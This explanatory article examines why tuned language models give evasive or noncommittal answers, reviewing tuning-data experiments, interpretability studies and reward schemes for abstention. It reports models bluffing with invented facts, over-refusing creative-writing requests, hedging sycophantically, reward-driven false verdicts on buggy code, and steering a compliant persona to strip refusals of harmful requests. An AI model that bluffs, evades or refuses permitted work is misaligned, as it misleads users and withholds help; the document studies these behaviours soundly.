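| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The formula for the fallback answer explains this well. When the ordinary answers contain only claims the model knows, the training data pairs unfamiliar subjects mainly with abstentions, so abstaining is the model's best guess when it lacks knowledge. But when hundreds of ordinary answers also confidently state facts it doesn't know, stating such facts becomes the better guess, and the 302 abstentions still in the data have little effect on how it answers unfamiliar questions. The researchers tested only one base model and did not control for the length of the ordinary answers, which fell along with the share of known claims.

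Removing unknown claims also made the model decline requests it could have handled. In a test of instruction-following, it declined 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. Among the questions in which Liu and colleagues replaced real nouns with invented ones, it abstained on 79% of those that were unanswerable, compared with 51% after ordinary instruction tuning. But judging by the precision and recall that Becker and colleagues report, abstentions on the answerable questions also rose, from about 24% to about 47%.

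Some of those abstentions may be correct, because a small model doesn't know the answer to every answerable question. Abstentions on creative writing tasks are harder to justify, since a model rarely needs facts it lacks to write a story. This result comes closest to showing a stock reply spread from questions a model can't answer to ones it can. But the rewritten training data also contained some needless abstentions, so the model may simply have copied them.

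Later training can change the fallback again. Becker and colleagues also tested the versions of OLMo 3 7B that Ai2 released after each training stage. The model abstained on 9 of the 500 biographies after instruction tuning, 200 after preference training with DPO, and 229 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In Tülu 3, by contrast, the reinforcement learning stage made abstention less common.

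Training on unfamiliar examples can also damage a model's existing knowledge. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on a mixture of known and unknown facts. Accuracy on other facts the models knew stayed high at first, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the models learned the unknown facts.

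The damage depended on the names in the new facts. When the researchers taught a model that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Names made of random letters and digits caused almost no damage, even with a million new facts. If tuning had only taught the models to answer regardless of what they knew, the kind of name should have made no difference.

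Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with similar old ones. This is compatible with the blind-guess account, which concerns questions the base model could never answer. But interference is a poor explanation for the reply about bugs, because interference would produce confident mistakes, such as putting Milan in Greece.

The models in these experiments have at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest assistants of 2026. A larger model holds more knowledge, so fewer examples in the same tuning data should be unfamiliar to it. Its fallback answer would then depend on a smaller and more obscure set of examples, so it would be hard to predict from the results for small models.

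### From unknown answers to odd questions

The Llama 2 experiments used test questions that resembled the tuning data and differed only in whether the model knew the answer. Kang and colleagues excluded questions unlike the tuning data, to which they said models tend to give nonsensical replies. "Are bugs real?" differs from both kinds of question because the model knows the answer and the format is ordinary, but few people would ask about the subject.

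The explanation applies to this question only if the tuning data contained questions whose content the model couldn't use, and many of those questions were paired with noncommittal answers. This is plausible but hard to check, because OpenAI has not released the tuning data for text-davinci-002.

This explanation also assumes that a model can fail to use a question's content even when it has learned the answer. The published replies give little support for this. Some included a yes for each meaning of "bugs", which requires understanding the question, and asking for a concise answer nearly always produced a direct one.

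A weaker version is that the model partly uses the content. Its reply might then be a blend:

$$P(y\mid x)=\big(1-u(x)\big)\,P_{\text{known}}(y\mid x)+u(x)\,Q^*(y)$$

Here $u(x)$ is how unfamiliar question $x$ is, from 0 to 1, $P_{\text{known}}$ is how the model would reply if it used the content fully, and $Q^*$ is the blind guess. With $u=0.36$ for bugs and close to 0 for bananas, the blend reproduces the rates that readers found for the noncommittal opening. But it could reproduce any rates if $u$ is chosen afterwards. It explains the rates only if $u$ is first measured in another way, for instance from the probability the base model assigns to the question. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions, and that many real questions are only partly unfamiliar.

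Finally, the fallback has to depend on the type of question. The formula gives one response for everything, whereas text-davinci-002 had several: 97 for random numbers, rectangles and lines for the shapes of letters, and "There is no one answer" for bugs. *Mysteries of mode collapse* contrasts this with the model that ended every story at a wedding party, whatever the prompt. janus suggested that separate stock replies might merge into one with further training. Having different fallbacks is reasonable, since a sentence about differing opinions can't answer a request for a random number, but each extra fallback makes the explanation harder to refute.

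An experimenter could test the extension by repeating the TriviaQA experiment with "There is no one answer to this question" in place of "I don't know". The experimenter would then ask the tuned model odd questions, such as "Are bugs real?" and "Are cows real?", along with ordinary questions on the same subjects. If the model gave the noncommittal reply to odd questions that it can answer when they are worded differently, the fallback would have spread to questions whose answers it knows. If it gave that reply only when it lacked the answer, the evasive reply about bugs would need another explanation.

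### A template for controversial questions

janus's first explanation was simpler: the tuning data probably taught the model to answer controversial questions without alienating anyone, and the question about bugs looked similar enough to get the same reply. One commenter suggested more specifically that the model had learned the noncommittal reply from questions like "Are ghosts real?" and "Are monsters real?" and then applied it too widely.

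This explanation fits the pattern of nouns better than a general fallback does. There is a well-known joke conspiracy theory that birds aren't real, and whether people or AIs are "real" sounds like a philosophical question. Nobody argues about whether bananas or cows are real, and the questions about them got a plain yes. The explanation doesn't require the model to lack any knowledge. It also accounts for the effect of asking for a concise answer, since discussing several viewpoints is less suitable in a short reply.

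This explanation is weak because people noticed the pattern after seeing the replies. To test it properly, researchers would ask volunteers how controversial "Are ... real?" sounds for a hundred nouns, and only then measure how often the model evades. "Are bugs real?" is an awkward case because it isn't obviously more controversial than "Are cows real?" Perhaps the template seemed to fit because "bugs" can also mean software faults.

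janus gave up the template explanation because of the story about LaMDA's lawyer, who kept leaving early. Tuning data would hardly contain enough forum stories to teach a model that ending. But the original GPT-3 later produced the same ending without tuning, so this is now a weak objection. The favourite random number is a better one, because no habit of avoiding controversy leads to 97. Even so, a preference for one number isn't an evasive answer, and the two may have different causes.

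### Sharpening towards the likeliest answer

Another commenter thought that tuning mainly trains a model to stick to its most likely answer. A base model imitates the variety of its training text, whereas a user wants the best single reply. For example, if a model assigns a claim an 80% chance of being true, the intended reply is "Probably" every time, not "Yes" 80% of the time and "No" the rest.

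The temperature tests ruled out the simplest form of this idea, in which tuning sharpens all probabilities by the same factor. A more selective sharpening could still explain why the replies were so similar, and training on highly rated answers could produce it even without RLHF. For example, if a model gives a noncommittal reply 40% of the time, and raters give full marks to half of those replies but to only 30% of the direct ones, noncommittal replies make up 53% of the answers with full marks. If a model trained on these answers goes through the same selection, the share rises to 65%.

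Sharpening should strengthen a preference that the base model already has. But when the models were asked for random numbers, the favourite changed from 42 to 97. janus found no apparent relation between text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers and that of either the original GPT-3 or code-davinci-002, the more likely starting point. Tuning had changed which answers the model preferred as well as how strongly it preferred them.

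The bare question about bugs is also hard to explain by strong sharpening, because "Yes" and "There" were almost equally likely as opening words. Strong sharpening would have widened any gap between them, so their probabilities would have had to be almost exactly equal before it.

In their follow-up post, the Conjecture researchers who tried to reproduce the results argued that supervised tuning might sharpen a model more than RLHF does, because RLHF's KL penalty keeps the variety of the model's output close to the base model's and supervised tuning usually has no such penalty. This agrees with their finding that the spike at 97 was missing from text-davinci-003. The argument would not hold for developers who set the penalty very low, as Anthropic did in 2022.

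Sharpening, whatever its cause, can explain why a model repeats an answer but not why that answer is evasive. If a model's most likely answer were "Yes, insects are real", sharpening would make it say so every time. Something else must make the noncommittal reply the most likely one.

### A single cautious character

A third group of explanations concerns who the model is imitating. A base model is trained on text by millions of people and has to infer from the prompt what sort of person is writing. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) describes early language models as having incoherent personalities for this reason, and later ones as having consistent personas that researchers imposed through alignment.

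One commenter on janus's post argued that tuning removes the model's uncertainty about who is speaking. In this account, developers combine many raters' judgements into one dataset, and the model learns to write as the single character who would please them all. The commenter described this character as an obedient clerk who equivocates on some questions and insists on one answer to others.

The explanation fits the imitation Python session well. A program's output doesn't depend on the personality of whoever runs it, so a model that has settled on one character should still produce random numbers there. When janus put the same code inside a conversation, the assistant was speaking again, and the numbers became less evenly spread. In the experiment with Pythia 12B, describing a polite assistant was enough to make a base model refuse every harmful request, which also suggests that a character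 can come with a habit of declining.

But a cautious clerk has no more reason to hedge about people than about bananas. To explain why the model treats them differently, the character would need to have learned which subjects call for caution, so the explanation would again depend on the template for controversial questions. Also, a clerk who both equivocates and insists on one answer is compatible with almost any reply, so neither evasion nor bluffing could count as evidence against the idea.

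The commenter's suggested remedy would make a better test. Developers could label each judgement with the rater who made it, train the model on the labelled judgements, and then ask it to answer in the style of different raters, including invented ones. If combining the raters caused the noncommittal reply, the model should give a firm yes in some styles and a firm no in others on questions that divide people. It should say yes in nearly every style when asked whether insects exist.

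Each explanation also implies a different way to get rid of the reply:

| Explanation | Change in training that should reduce evasion about bugs |
|---|---|
| Fallback for content the model can't use | Replace noncommittal answers to questions beyond the model's knowledge with "I don't know" |
| Template for controversial questions | Add questions that sound controversial but have settled answers, and answer them directly |
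| Sharpening | Keep several differently worded good answers to each question instead of only the top-rated ones |
| Single cautious character | Keep each rater's judgements separate |

Someone with an open base model could make these changes one at a time, starting from the same tuning data. The sharpening explanation is the easiest to distinguish from the others. If it is right, keeping more varied answers should make the wording less repetitive without necessarily making the model more likely to say yes. The fallback and template explanations are harder to separate because a question can be both obscure and controversial. To separate them, the added examples would have to cover subjects the base model knows well, such as whether the Moon landings happened. If a few hundred of those examples stopped the model from hedging about bugs and birds, missing knowledge would have contributed little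 to the hedging.

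## What happens inside a model that declines to answer?

The evidence so far comes from what models write, but researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes before it writes anything. They have found internal signals that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and changing these signals can make a model decline to answer or invent an answer. It is less certain that models depend on these particular signals in ordinary use.

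### Features and steering

A language model passes each token of a prompt through a stack of layers. It represents the token as a list of numbers, often a few thousand long, and each layer updates the list by adding its output to those numbers. Individual numbers are usually hard to interpret because each one helps represent many unrelated concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that breaks the list into more meaningful parts. It learns a large dictionary of fixed patterns and rebuilds the model's list $x$ by adding up a few of them:

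$$x\approx b+\sum_j a_j d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is one pattern, called a feature, $a_j$ is how active it is on this token, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the number of active features, so most of the $a_j$ are zero on any token. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the text on which it is active, so a label such as "unknown name" is their interpretation.

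Steering means adding a multiple of a pattern to the list while the model is running:

$$x\leftarrow x+\alpha d_j$$

If the reply changes, the later layers respond to that pattern, though perhaps only because $\alpha$ is far larger than anything the model produces by itself.

### A signal for unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for such features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the base models to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as who directed a film. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest.

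They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on one group than on the other. A feature active on 80% of unknown films and 10% of known ones, for example, would score 0.7 for films. They then picked the features with the highest minimum score across the four types of name. In the 2-billion-parameter model (2B), the best "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". The best "known" feature was active on the real names.

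The sparse autoencoders had learned their features from the base model, but these features also worked in the chat version, which Google had tuned partly on examples of declining to answer. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in the 2B chat model, it abstained on almost 100% of questions about unknown names and also declined a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the model's weights so that no layer could write the "unknown" feature, abstentions fell sharply. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

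The chat model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but steering it by strengthening the "known" feature made it invent an answer. Across the whole set of questions, however, strengthening that feature reduced abstentions only slightly.

Steering may have removed the model's ability to answer the question about the famous player, so its reply may not be evasive even though the unsteered model could answer. Attention heads, the components that carry information from one token's position to another, normally fetch facts from the position of the name. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made these heads take less information from that position, even when the name was well known. If the fact never reached the end of the prompt, the reply was an abstention caused by the experiment.

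These results suggest that tuning connected a reply to a signal the base model already had for distinguishing familiar names from unfamiliar ones. That would help explain the experiment in which Llama 2 learned to fall back on "I don't know" only when those words accompanied unfamiliar questions.

A model can have an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar and still report it inaccurately. Ferrando and colleagues asked the 2B chat model whether it was sure it knew each name, allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature on known names made it lean less towards "yes".

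### Abstention as a default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model. In this account, the model abstains by default because the chat format itself activates features that lead it to say it lacks the information to answer. If the question is about a familiar person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names suppress this default and the model answers. The name Michael Batkin does not activate those features strongly enough, so the model abstains.

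When given a sentence about Batkin's sport without the chat format, the same model completed it with "pickleball". Declining by default therefore depends on the model answering as an assistant, and when it simply continues a sentence, it guesses as a base model would.

The model makes up an answer when a name is familiar enough to suppress its default of declining but the requested fact is missing. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave a famous paper that he did not write. Asked the same about a less famous researcher, it replied that it could not name one with confidence.

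Anthropic tested the explanation by activating the "known answer" features or suppressing the ones for abstention. Either change made the model claim fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess. But the interventions had to be strong compared with the features' natural activity, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to stop the model from answering about Jordan. The method also captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and some of the mechanisms it identifies may be artefacts of the tools.

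If noncommittal replies came from a similar default, a model could evade a question whose answer it had learned whenever the wording was odd enough that nothing suppressed the stock reply. This would fit the finding that text-davinci-002 nearly always gave a clear and concise answer about bugs when asked for one. But the default Anthropic described leads a model to say that it lacks information, and nobody has shown that a default towards "There is no one answer" exists.

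### Do models use these features without steering?

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) repeated the steering experiment on the 2B chat model, then checked whether the features matter at their natural strength. Steering with the "unknown" feature raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown names, reproducing the original effect. But the published method adds a vector about twice as large as the model's entire activation vector.

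Che and Li next set the feature, at the last token of the name, to a value near the top of its natural range. Abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2), so there may have been no effect. When they instead set the feature at the same token to the value it reaches under steering, which was higher than any the model had produced unaided, abstention rose by 12 points.

They also exchanged feature values between matched questions. One question in each pair concerned a known name and the other an unknown name. Suppose $A_{\text{known}}$ and $A_{\text{unknown}}$ are the rates of abstention on the two groups. If $A_{\text{copied}}$ is the rate on known names after each question receives the feature value from its unknown partner, the share of the gap that the feature reproduces is

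$$\rho=\frac{A_{\text{copied}}-A_{\text{known}}}{A_{\text{unknown}}-A_{\text{known}}}$$

A value of 1 would mean that the feature alone produced the usual rate of abstention on unknown names. The value for the "unknown" feature was 0.12. The natural gap in Gemma was 27.7 points, so copying the feature raised abstention by only about 3 points. Copying the feature's value from a known name to an unknown one measures how much of the gap disappears.

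| What the researchers copied | Share of the gap reproduced | Share of the gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| "Known" feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Average difference between known and unknown names, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Average difference between known and unknown names, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Features for singular and plural verbs, Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |

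The verb features show that the test can detect a feature set a model uses. For the two published name features, none of the four effects was clearly different from zero.

The rows labelled "average difference" use a broader signal than a single feature. Che and Li subtracted the average list of numbers for known names from the average for unknown ones, and copied each question's position along the resulting direction. In Llama, adding this signal was nearly enough to produce abstention, but removing it hardly reduced abstention, perhaps because other parts of the model carried the same information. In Gemma, removing the signal had more effect than adding it. Familiarity seems to affect abstention in both models, through more than one feature and in different ways.

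This weakens the claim that tuning made abstention depend on the particular features Ferrando and colleagues found. More broadly, it is still plausible that tuning made abstention depend on some existing signal of familiarity. Che and Li's experiment can't confirm this, because they calculated the average differences in tuned models and did not look for them in the base versions. They also changed only one token at one layer, so they could have missed an effect spread over several tokens or layers.

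Another of their tests compared factual questions that used an entity's common name with the same questions using a rare alias, such as "BFP4F" for the video game *Battlefield Play4Free*. Across 500 pairs, the model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the model's complete list of numbers at the name from the common-name question into the alias question recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the "known" feature recovered none. Unfamiliar wording can therefore keep a model from using facts it has learned, but this feature does not seem to be the cause.

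### Refusals and the model's persona

Refusals of harmful requests also have an internal direction, which researchers find by comparing a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) asked whether the persona a model adopts determines if that signal leads to a refusal. They studied the tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They found a direction for a compliant persona by comparing the models' activations under instructions to behave compliantly with those under contrasting instructions.

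When Zhong and Li strengthened the compliant persona, Llama's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen's fell from 69.0% to 31.9%. But the steered replies were not always useful. Over half of Llama's were classified as degenerate output, such as incoherent text.

Adding the refusal signal back at an early layer did not restore Llama's refusals, but adding it at late layers partly did. Zhong and Li concluded that the persona acts after the model has computed the refusal signal, by controlling whether the signal affects the reply. They warn that the early addition may have caused a separate failure, which makes the comparison between early and late layers less reliable.

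Their main evidence is that removing the persona direction brought Llama's refusal rate back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction had no effect. But removal worked best at the layer where they had added the persona, so it may have done little more than cancel their own intervention. As with the name features, the experiment shows that a strong artificial signal can control the reply, but not how much the model's natural persona affects it.

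According to the persona explanation for evasive answers, tuning gives a model one cautious character. Zhong and Li's results make it more plausible that a character can control whether a model declines. However, the compliant persona was almost unrelated to the direction they used for the default assistant, so weakening refusals is not just a matter of making the model less like an assistant. They also measured refusals of harmful requests, which give a cautious character a reason to decline that questions about insects do not.

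### Noncommittal replies

No published study appears to have traced the internal causes of the reply "There is no one answer to this question". *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) describes similar replies among models' responses to opinions from a Reddit forum. Some that took no stance restated the user's opinion and added that "there are many perspectives". Others addressed the user's feelings or only the least disputed part of the post. Reading the replies can't show whether the model computed an assessment and then left it out.

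A model may decline to answer because of an internal signal that the question is ambiguous. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to detect such a signal inside three tuned models. The classifiers separated questions that lacked a detail, such as a time or place, from clearer ones with 91% to 97% accuracy. They may have partly detected the extra detail itself, since the clear questions contained it. But changing a few of the internal values that the classifiers relied on also made the models answer directly less often and ask for clarification or decline more often.

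"Bugs" is an ambiguous word, so the same ambiguity signal might contribute to the reply about bugs. Che and Li's method could test this in an open model that still gives such replies. Researchers would copy the signal's natural value from "Are bugs real?" into "Are cows real?" and check whether the model still answers with a plain yes. Doing the same with a familiarity signal would test whether the model treats bugs as something unknown.

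The closest study to noncommittal replies is by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. Their questions include some with no definitive answer, such as unsolved problems and future events. They examined ten tuned models, using the raw scores $z$ that the model gives to possible first tokens of its reply:

$$\Delta=z_{\text{answer}}-z_{\text{abstain}}$$

Here $z_{\text{answer}}$ is the highest score of any token that begins an answer, and $z_{\text{abstain}}$ is the highest score of any token that begins an abstention. On one unanswerable question, $\Delta$ was 3.25 in Qwen 3.5 4B, so the top-scoring answer token was about 26 times as likely as the top-scoring abstention token.

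In these models, the score for answering rose through the earlier layers. Components that favour abstention counteracted it mainly in the last fifth of the layers, often too weakly to change the result. This fits poorly with Anthropic's account, in which the model abstains by default and answers only if something suppresses that default. The models and methods differ, and Anthropic studied questions about people, so each account could be correct for the cases it covers.

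Strengthening the components that promote abstention reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also raised needless abstentions on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small classifier that read each component's contribution separately did better, with needless abstentions at 12.7%. The models therefore contained information about which questions were answerable that they did not fully use in their replies.

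The measure can miss evasive answers. In their main analysis, Nguyen and colleagues counted a response as an abstention only if its first token was one of 17, including "I", "Unfortunately" and "Uncertain". "There" was not on the list, so a model that began with "There is no one answer to this question" would have been counted as committing to an answer.

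## Can a reward be set that stops evasion without causing bluffing?

For questions with checkable answers, a reward can in theory stop evasion without causing bluffing. It gives a model more points for answering when the model is likely to be right, and more for saying "I don't know" when it isn't. In experiments, however, models trained on such rewards have often moved towards answering nearly everything or declining nearly everything, including questions they could answer.

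### The threshold for answering

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p-(1-p)L$$

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is the better choice when

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Penalty L | Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Average score for an answer that is 60% likely to be right |
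|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

If a reward gives credit only for correct answers and doesn't penalize wrong ones, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". An evasive answer such as "There is no one answer to this question" gets zero, the same as "I don't know", so this reward discourages evasion and honest abstention equally and encourages bluffing.

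A penalty for wrong answers makes it worthwhile to abstain on hard questions but not to evade easy ones. If a model has a 99% chance of being right when it says that insects exist, saying so is better than abstaining at any penalty below 99.

C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970 for recognition systems that can reject an input. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, gives the general form for any three rewards:

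$$p^*=\frac{R_{\text{abstain}}-R_{\text{wrong}}}{R_{\text{correct}}-R_{\text{wrong}}}$$

Raising the reward for abstaining raises the confidence threshold for answering, as does raising the penalty for errors. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, the threshold is 50% when abstaining earns 0, but only 25% when it earns −0.5.

### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Most benchmarks set the penalty for a wrong answer to 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is why models still bluff after tuning. They asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

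They argue that pretraining produces errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Tuning could teach the model to abstain on these, but developers want high benchmark scores. Under right-or-wrong grading, a model that guesses when unsure scores higher than an otherwise identical model that admits it is unsure.

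Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply containing invented facts.

They propose stating the threshold in the question. For example, a benchmark question might include an instruction to answer only if more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) One model can then do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains. The argument later appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

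The 2025 paper supports its claim about tuning with a proof and a survey of benchmarks, but no training experiment. The proof shows that guessing maximises a benchmark score, but that score is not a training reward and mainly affects which models developers release. Ravikumar points out that the effect is more direct when developers also use a benchmark's questions for reinforcement learning, because the model then gets no reward for declining. The drop in abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues found in reasoning models is consistent with this. But Ravikumar accepts that tuning for honesty has improved abstention in deployed models while the main benchmarks stayed the same, so benchmark scoring can't be the only obstacle.

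Adding a penalty changes the rankings considerably. Ravikumar rescored published results for eight models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1. GPT-4o dropped from second place to sixth, behind Claude 3 Haiku:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Score with a penalty of 1 |
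|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | −22.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | −14.5 |
| A model that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Claude 3 Haiku lost fewer points because it attempted fewer questions, not because it chose them well. It was right on about 21% of the questions it attempted, compared with 39% for GPT-4o. A model that declined every question would have beaten all eight models. The instructions didn't mention the penalty, so the new ranking doesn't show how the models would have behaved if told about it.

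### Training with a reward for "I don't know"

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which raising the reward for abstention did not raise accuracy on the remaining answers. Accuracy would have risen if training had taught the model to follow the threshold question by question, because the model would have dropped its least certain answers first.

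The researchers trained Granite-3.3-2B, a small tuned model from IBM, on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, and the researchers varied the reward for "I don't know". Before reinforcement learning, they tuned the model on data with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know", to make it more likely to abstain. The table also shows the threshold for each reward and the model's accuracy on the questions it answered, both calculated from the researchers' figures.

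| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 39% | 58% | 3% | 40% |
| −0.4 | 30% | 31% | 56% | 13% | 36% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 39% | 40% | 21% | 49% |
| −0.2 | 40% | 28% | 34% | 38% | 45% |
| −0.1 | 45% | 20% | 38% | 42% | 34% |
| 0 | 50% | 13% | 14% | 73% | 48% |

When the reward rose from −0.25 to 0, the share of questions the model answered fell from 79% to 27%, but its accuracy on them hardly changed. The questions it stopped answering seem to be ones it would have got right about as often as those it still answered. With only about 100 test questions, small differences between the rows mean little, but the drop in correct answers from 39% to 13% of all questions is too large to be chance.

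The random labels may be partly to blame because, as in Kang and colleagues' experiments, they taught the model to say "I don't know" without teaching it when to say it. When Jha and colleagues skipped the training on random labels and used only reinforcement learning, Granite abstained more selectively. With a reward of 0, it abstained on 78% of the questions and was right on about 71% of those it answered.

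Even so, at a reward of 0.3 the model abstained on every question. The threshold at that reward is 65%, so the model should have kept answering at least some of the questions that it got right 71% of the time.

A larger model, Qwen-3-4B, did better at the same reward of 0.3. Its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% and its correct answers from 67.5% to 48%, so its accuracy when answering rose to about 82%. This might be a good trade for a medical question, but the model still lost more than a quarter of its correct answers.

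A reward also has no effect on a reply that the model never tries. On a set of difficult maths problems, Granite initially said "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time. The training algorithm compares eight replies to each problem, so only about one group in 400 would contain an abstention. Reinforcement learning alone raised the model's accuracy from about 46% to 66%, but the model still never abstained.

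### Predicting when a model stops answering

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) offer a way to predict whether a given penalty for wrong answers will make a model stop answering. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small tuned model, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer earned $-L$.

Before this training, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. If $p$ stands for that average, answering and abstaining earn the same at a critical penalty of

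$$L^*=\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{0.701}{0.299}\approx 2.34$$

The prediction is that the model will keep answering below this penalty, and that above it the model will stop unless its accuracy improves. The researchers trained it for 100 steps at four penalties, with two runs at the lowest and highest and one at each of the others:

| Penalty | Multiple of the critical penalty | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Abstentions after training |
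|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 37% | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 90% | At least 99% in both runs |

At the highest penalty, the model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. These abstentions were evasive because the model had been able to give the answer. Below the critical penalty, it made the opposite mistake, answering most of the problems where its chance of being right was below the threshold.

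The model's average accuracy matters so much because of how the training algorithm, GRPO, works. It samples several replies to the same problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. This favours answering a problem if the model's accuracy on it is above the threshold. But the model uses the same parameters for all problems, so an update that makes it more willing to answer one can make it more willing to answer others.

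In an invented example, half the problems are easy, with a 95% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 45% chance. The average success rate is 70%, close to the Qwen model's. The figures below are the average scores for answering.

| Penalty | Easy problems | Hard problems | All problems | If every problem moves together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +0.875 | −0.375 | +0.25 | The model answers the hard ones too |
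| 4 | +0.75 | −1.75 | −0.5 | The model declines the easy ones too |

At both penalties, the best policy is to answer the easy problems and decline the hard ones. A model that can only change its overall willingness to answer can't learn this policy.

Real models fall in between. At 1.25 times the critical penalty, the Qwen model abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts and on 1% of those it had solved more often, so it had partly learned which problems to decline.

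This run also kept answering, although its starting accuracy predicted that it would stop. Its accuracy on the problems it answered passed the required 75% within 40 steps, after which answering again earned more reward on average than abstaining. The improvement probably did not come only from skipping hard problems, because accuracy rose similarly at the lowest penalty, where the model hardly abstained. At four times the critical penalty, accuracy reached 80% in one run and 77% in the other, short of the required 90%, and the model stopped answering before it could improve further.

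The actual switch therefore lies between 1.25 and 4 times the predicted penalty. The formula identifies safe penalties better than it identifies those that will fail. These runs tested it on only one small model and one kind of problem.

### Paying too much for honesty

The same calculation can predict bluffing. Bottman and Oblomkov also trained models to judge whether short programs contained a bug. The verdict "correct" always earned a fixed amount $b$, because tests can show that a program is wrong but can't prove it right. The verdict "buggy" earned $r$ if the model gave an input on which the program failed, and nothing otherwise. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff. If the model finds a working counterexample with probability $p$, the honest verdict pays better when

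$$\frac{pr}{b}>1$$

The table shows results for two models with about 3 or 4 billion parameters, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder and a version of Phi-3.5, with one run at each setting.

| $pr/b$ | Buggy programs called buggy (Qwen, Phi) | Correct programs called correct (Qwen, Phi) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66%, 65% | 80%, 74% |
| 0.95 | 0%, 3% | 100%, 100% |
| 2 | 74%, 66% | 79%, 78% |
| 3 | 93%, 87% | 45%, 52% |

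Just below the critical ratio, both models almost always bluffed. At a ratio of 3, they found most of the bugs but also called about half of the correct programs buggy. Only the run at a ratio of 2 avoided both problems, and it improved bug-finding by 8 points in one model and 1 point in the other. Rewarding one verdict more highly made the models give it more often, including when it was wrong.

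The order of rewards matters too. In another task, the model had to say whether a statement followed from a set of facts and rules. On the harder version, models trained from the start at a ratio of 0.92 gave the honest verdict on at most 47% of the relevant puzzles by the end. When the researchers first rewarded only valid proofs and then switched to the 0.92 ratio, the model stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs. The first phase had raised its success rate from 66% to 77%, which was high enough for honesty to earn more reward than dishonesty.

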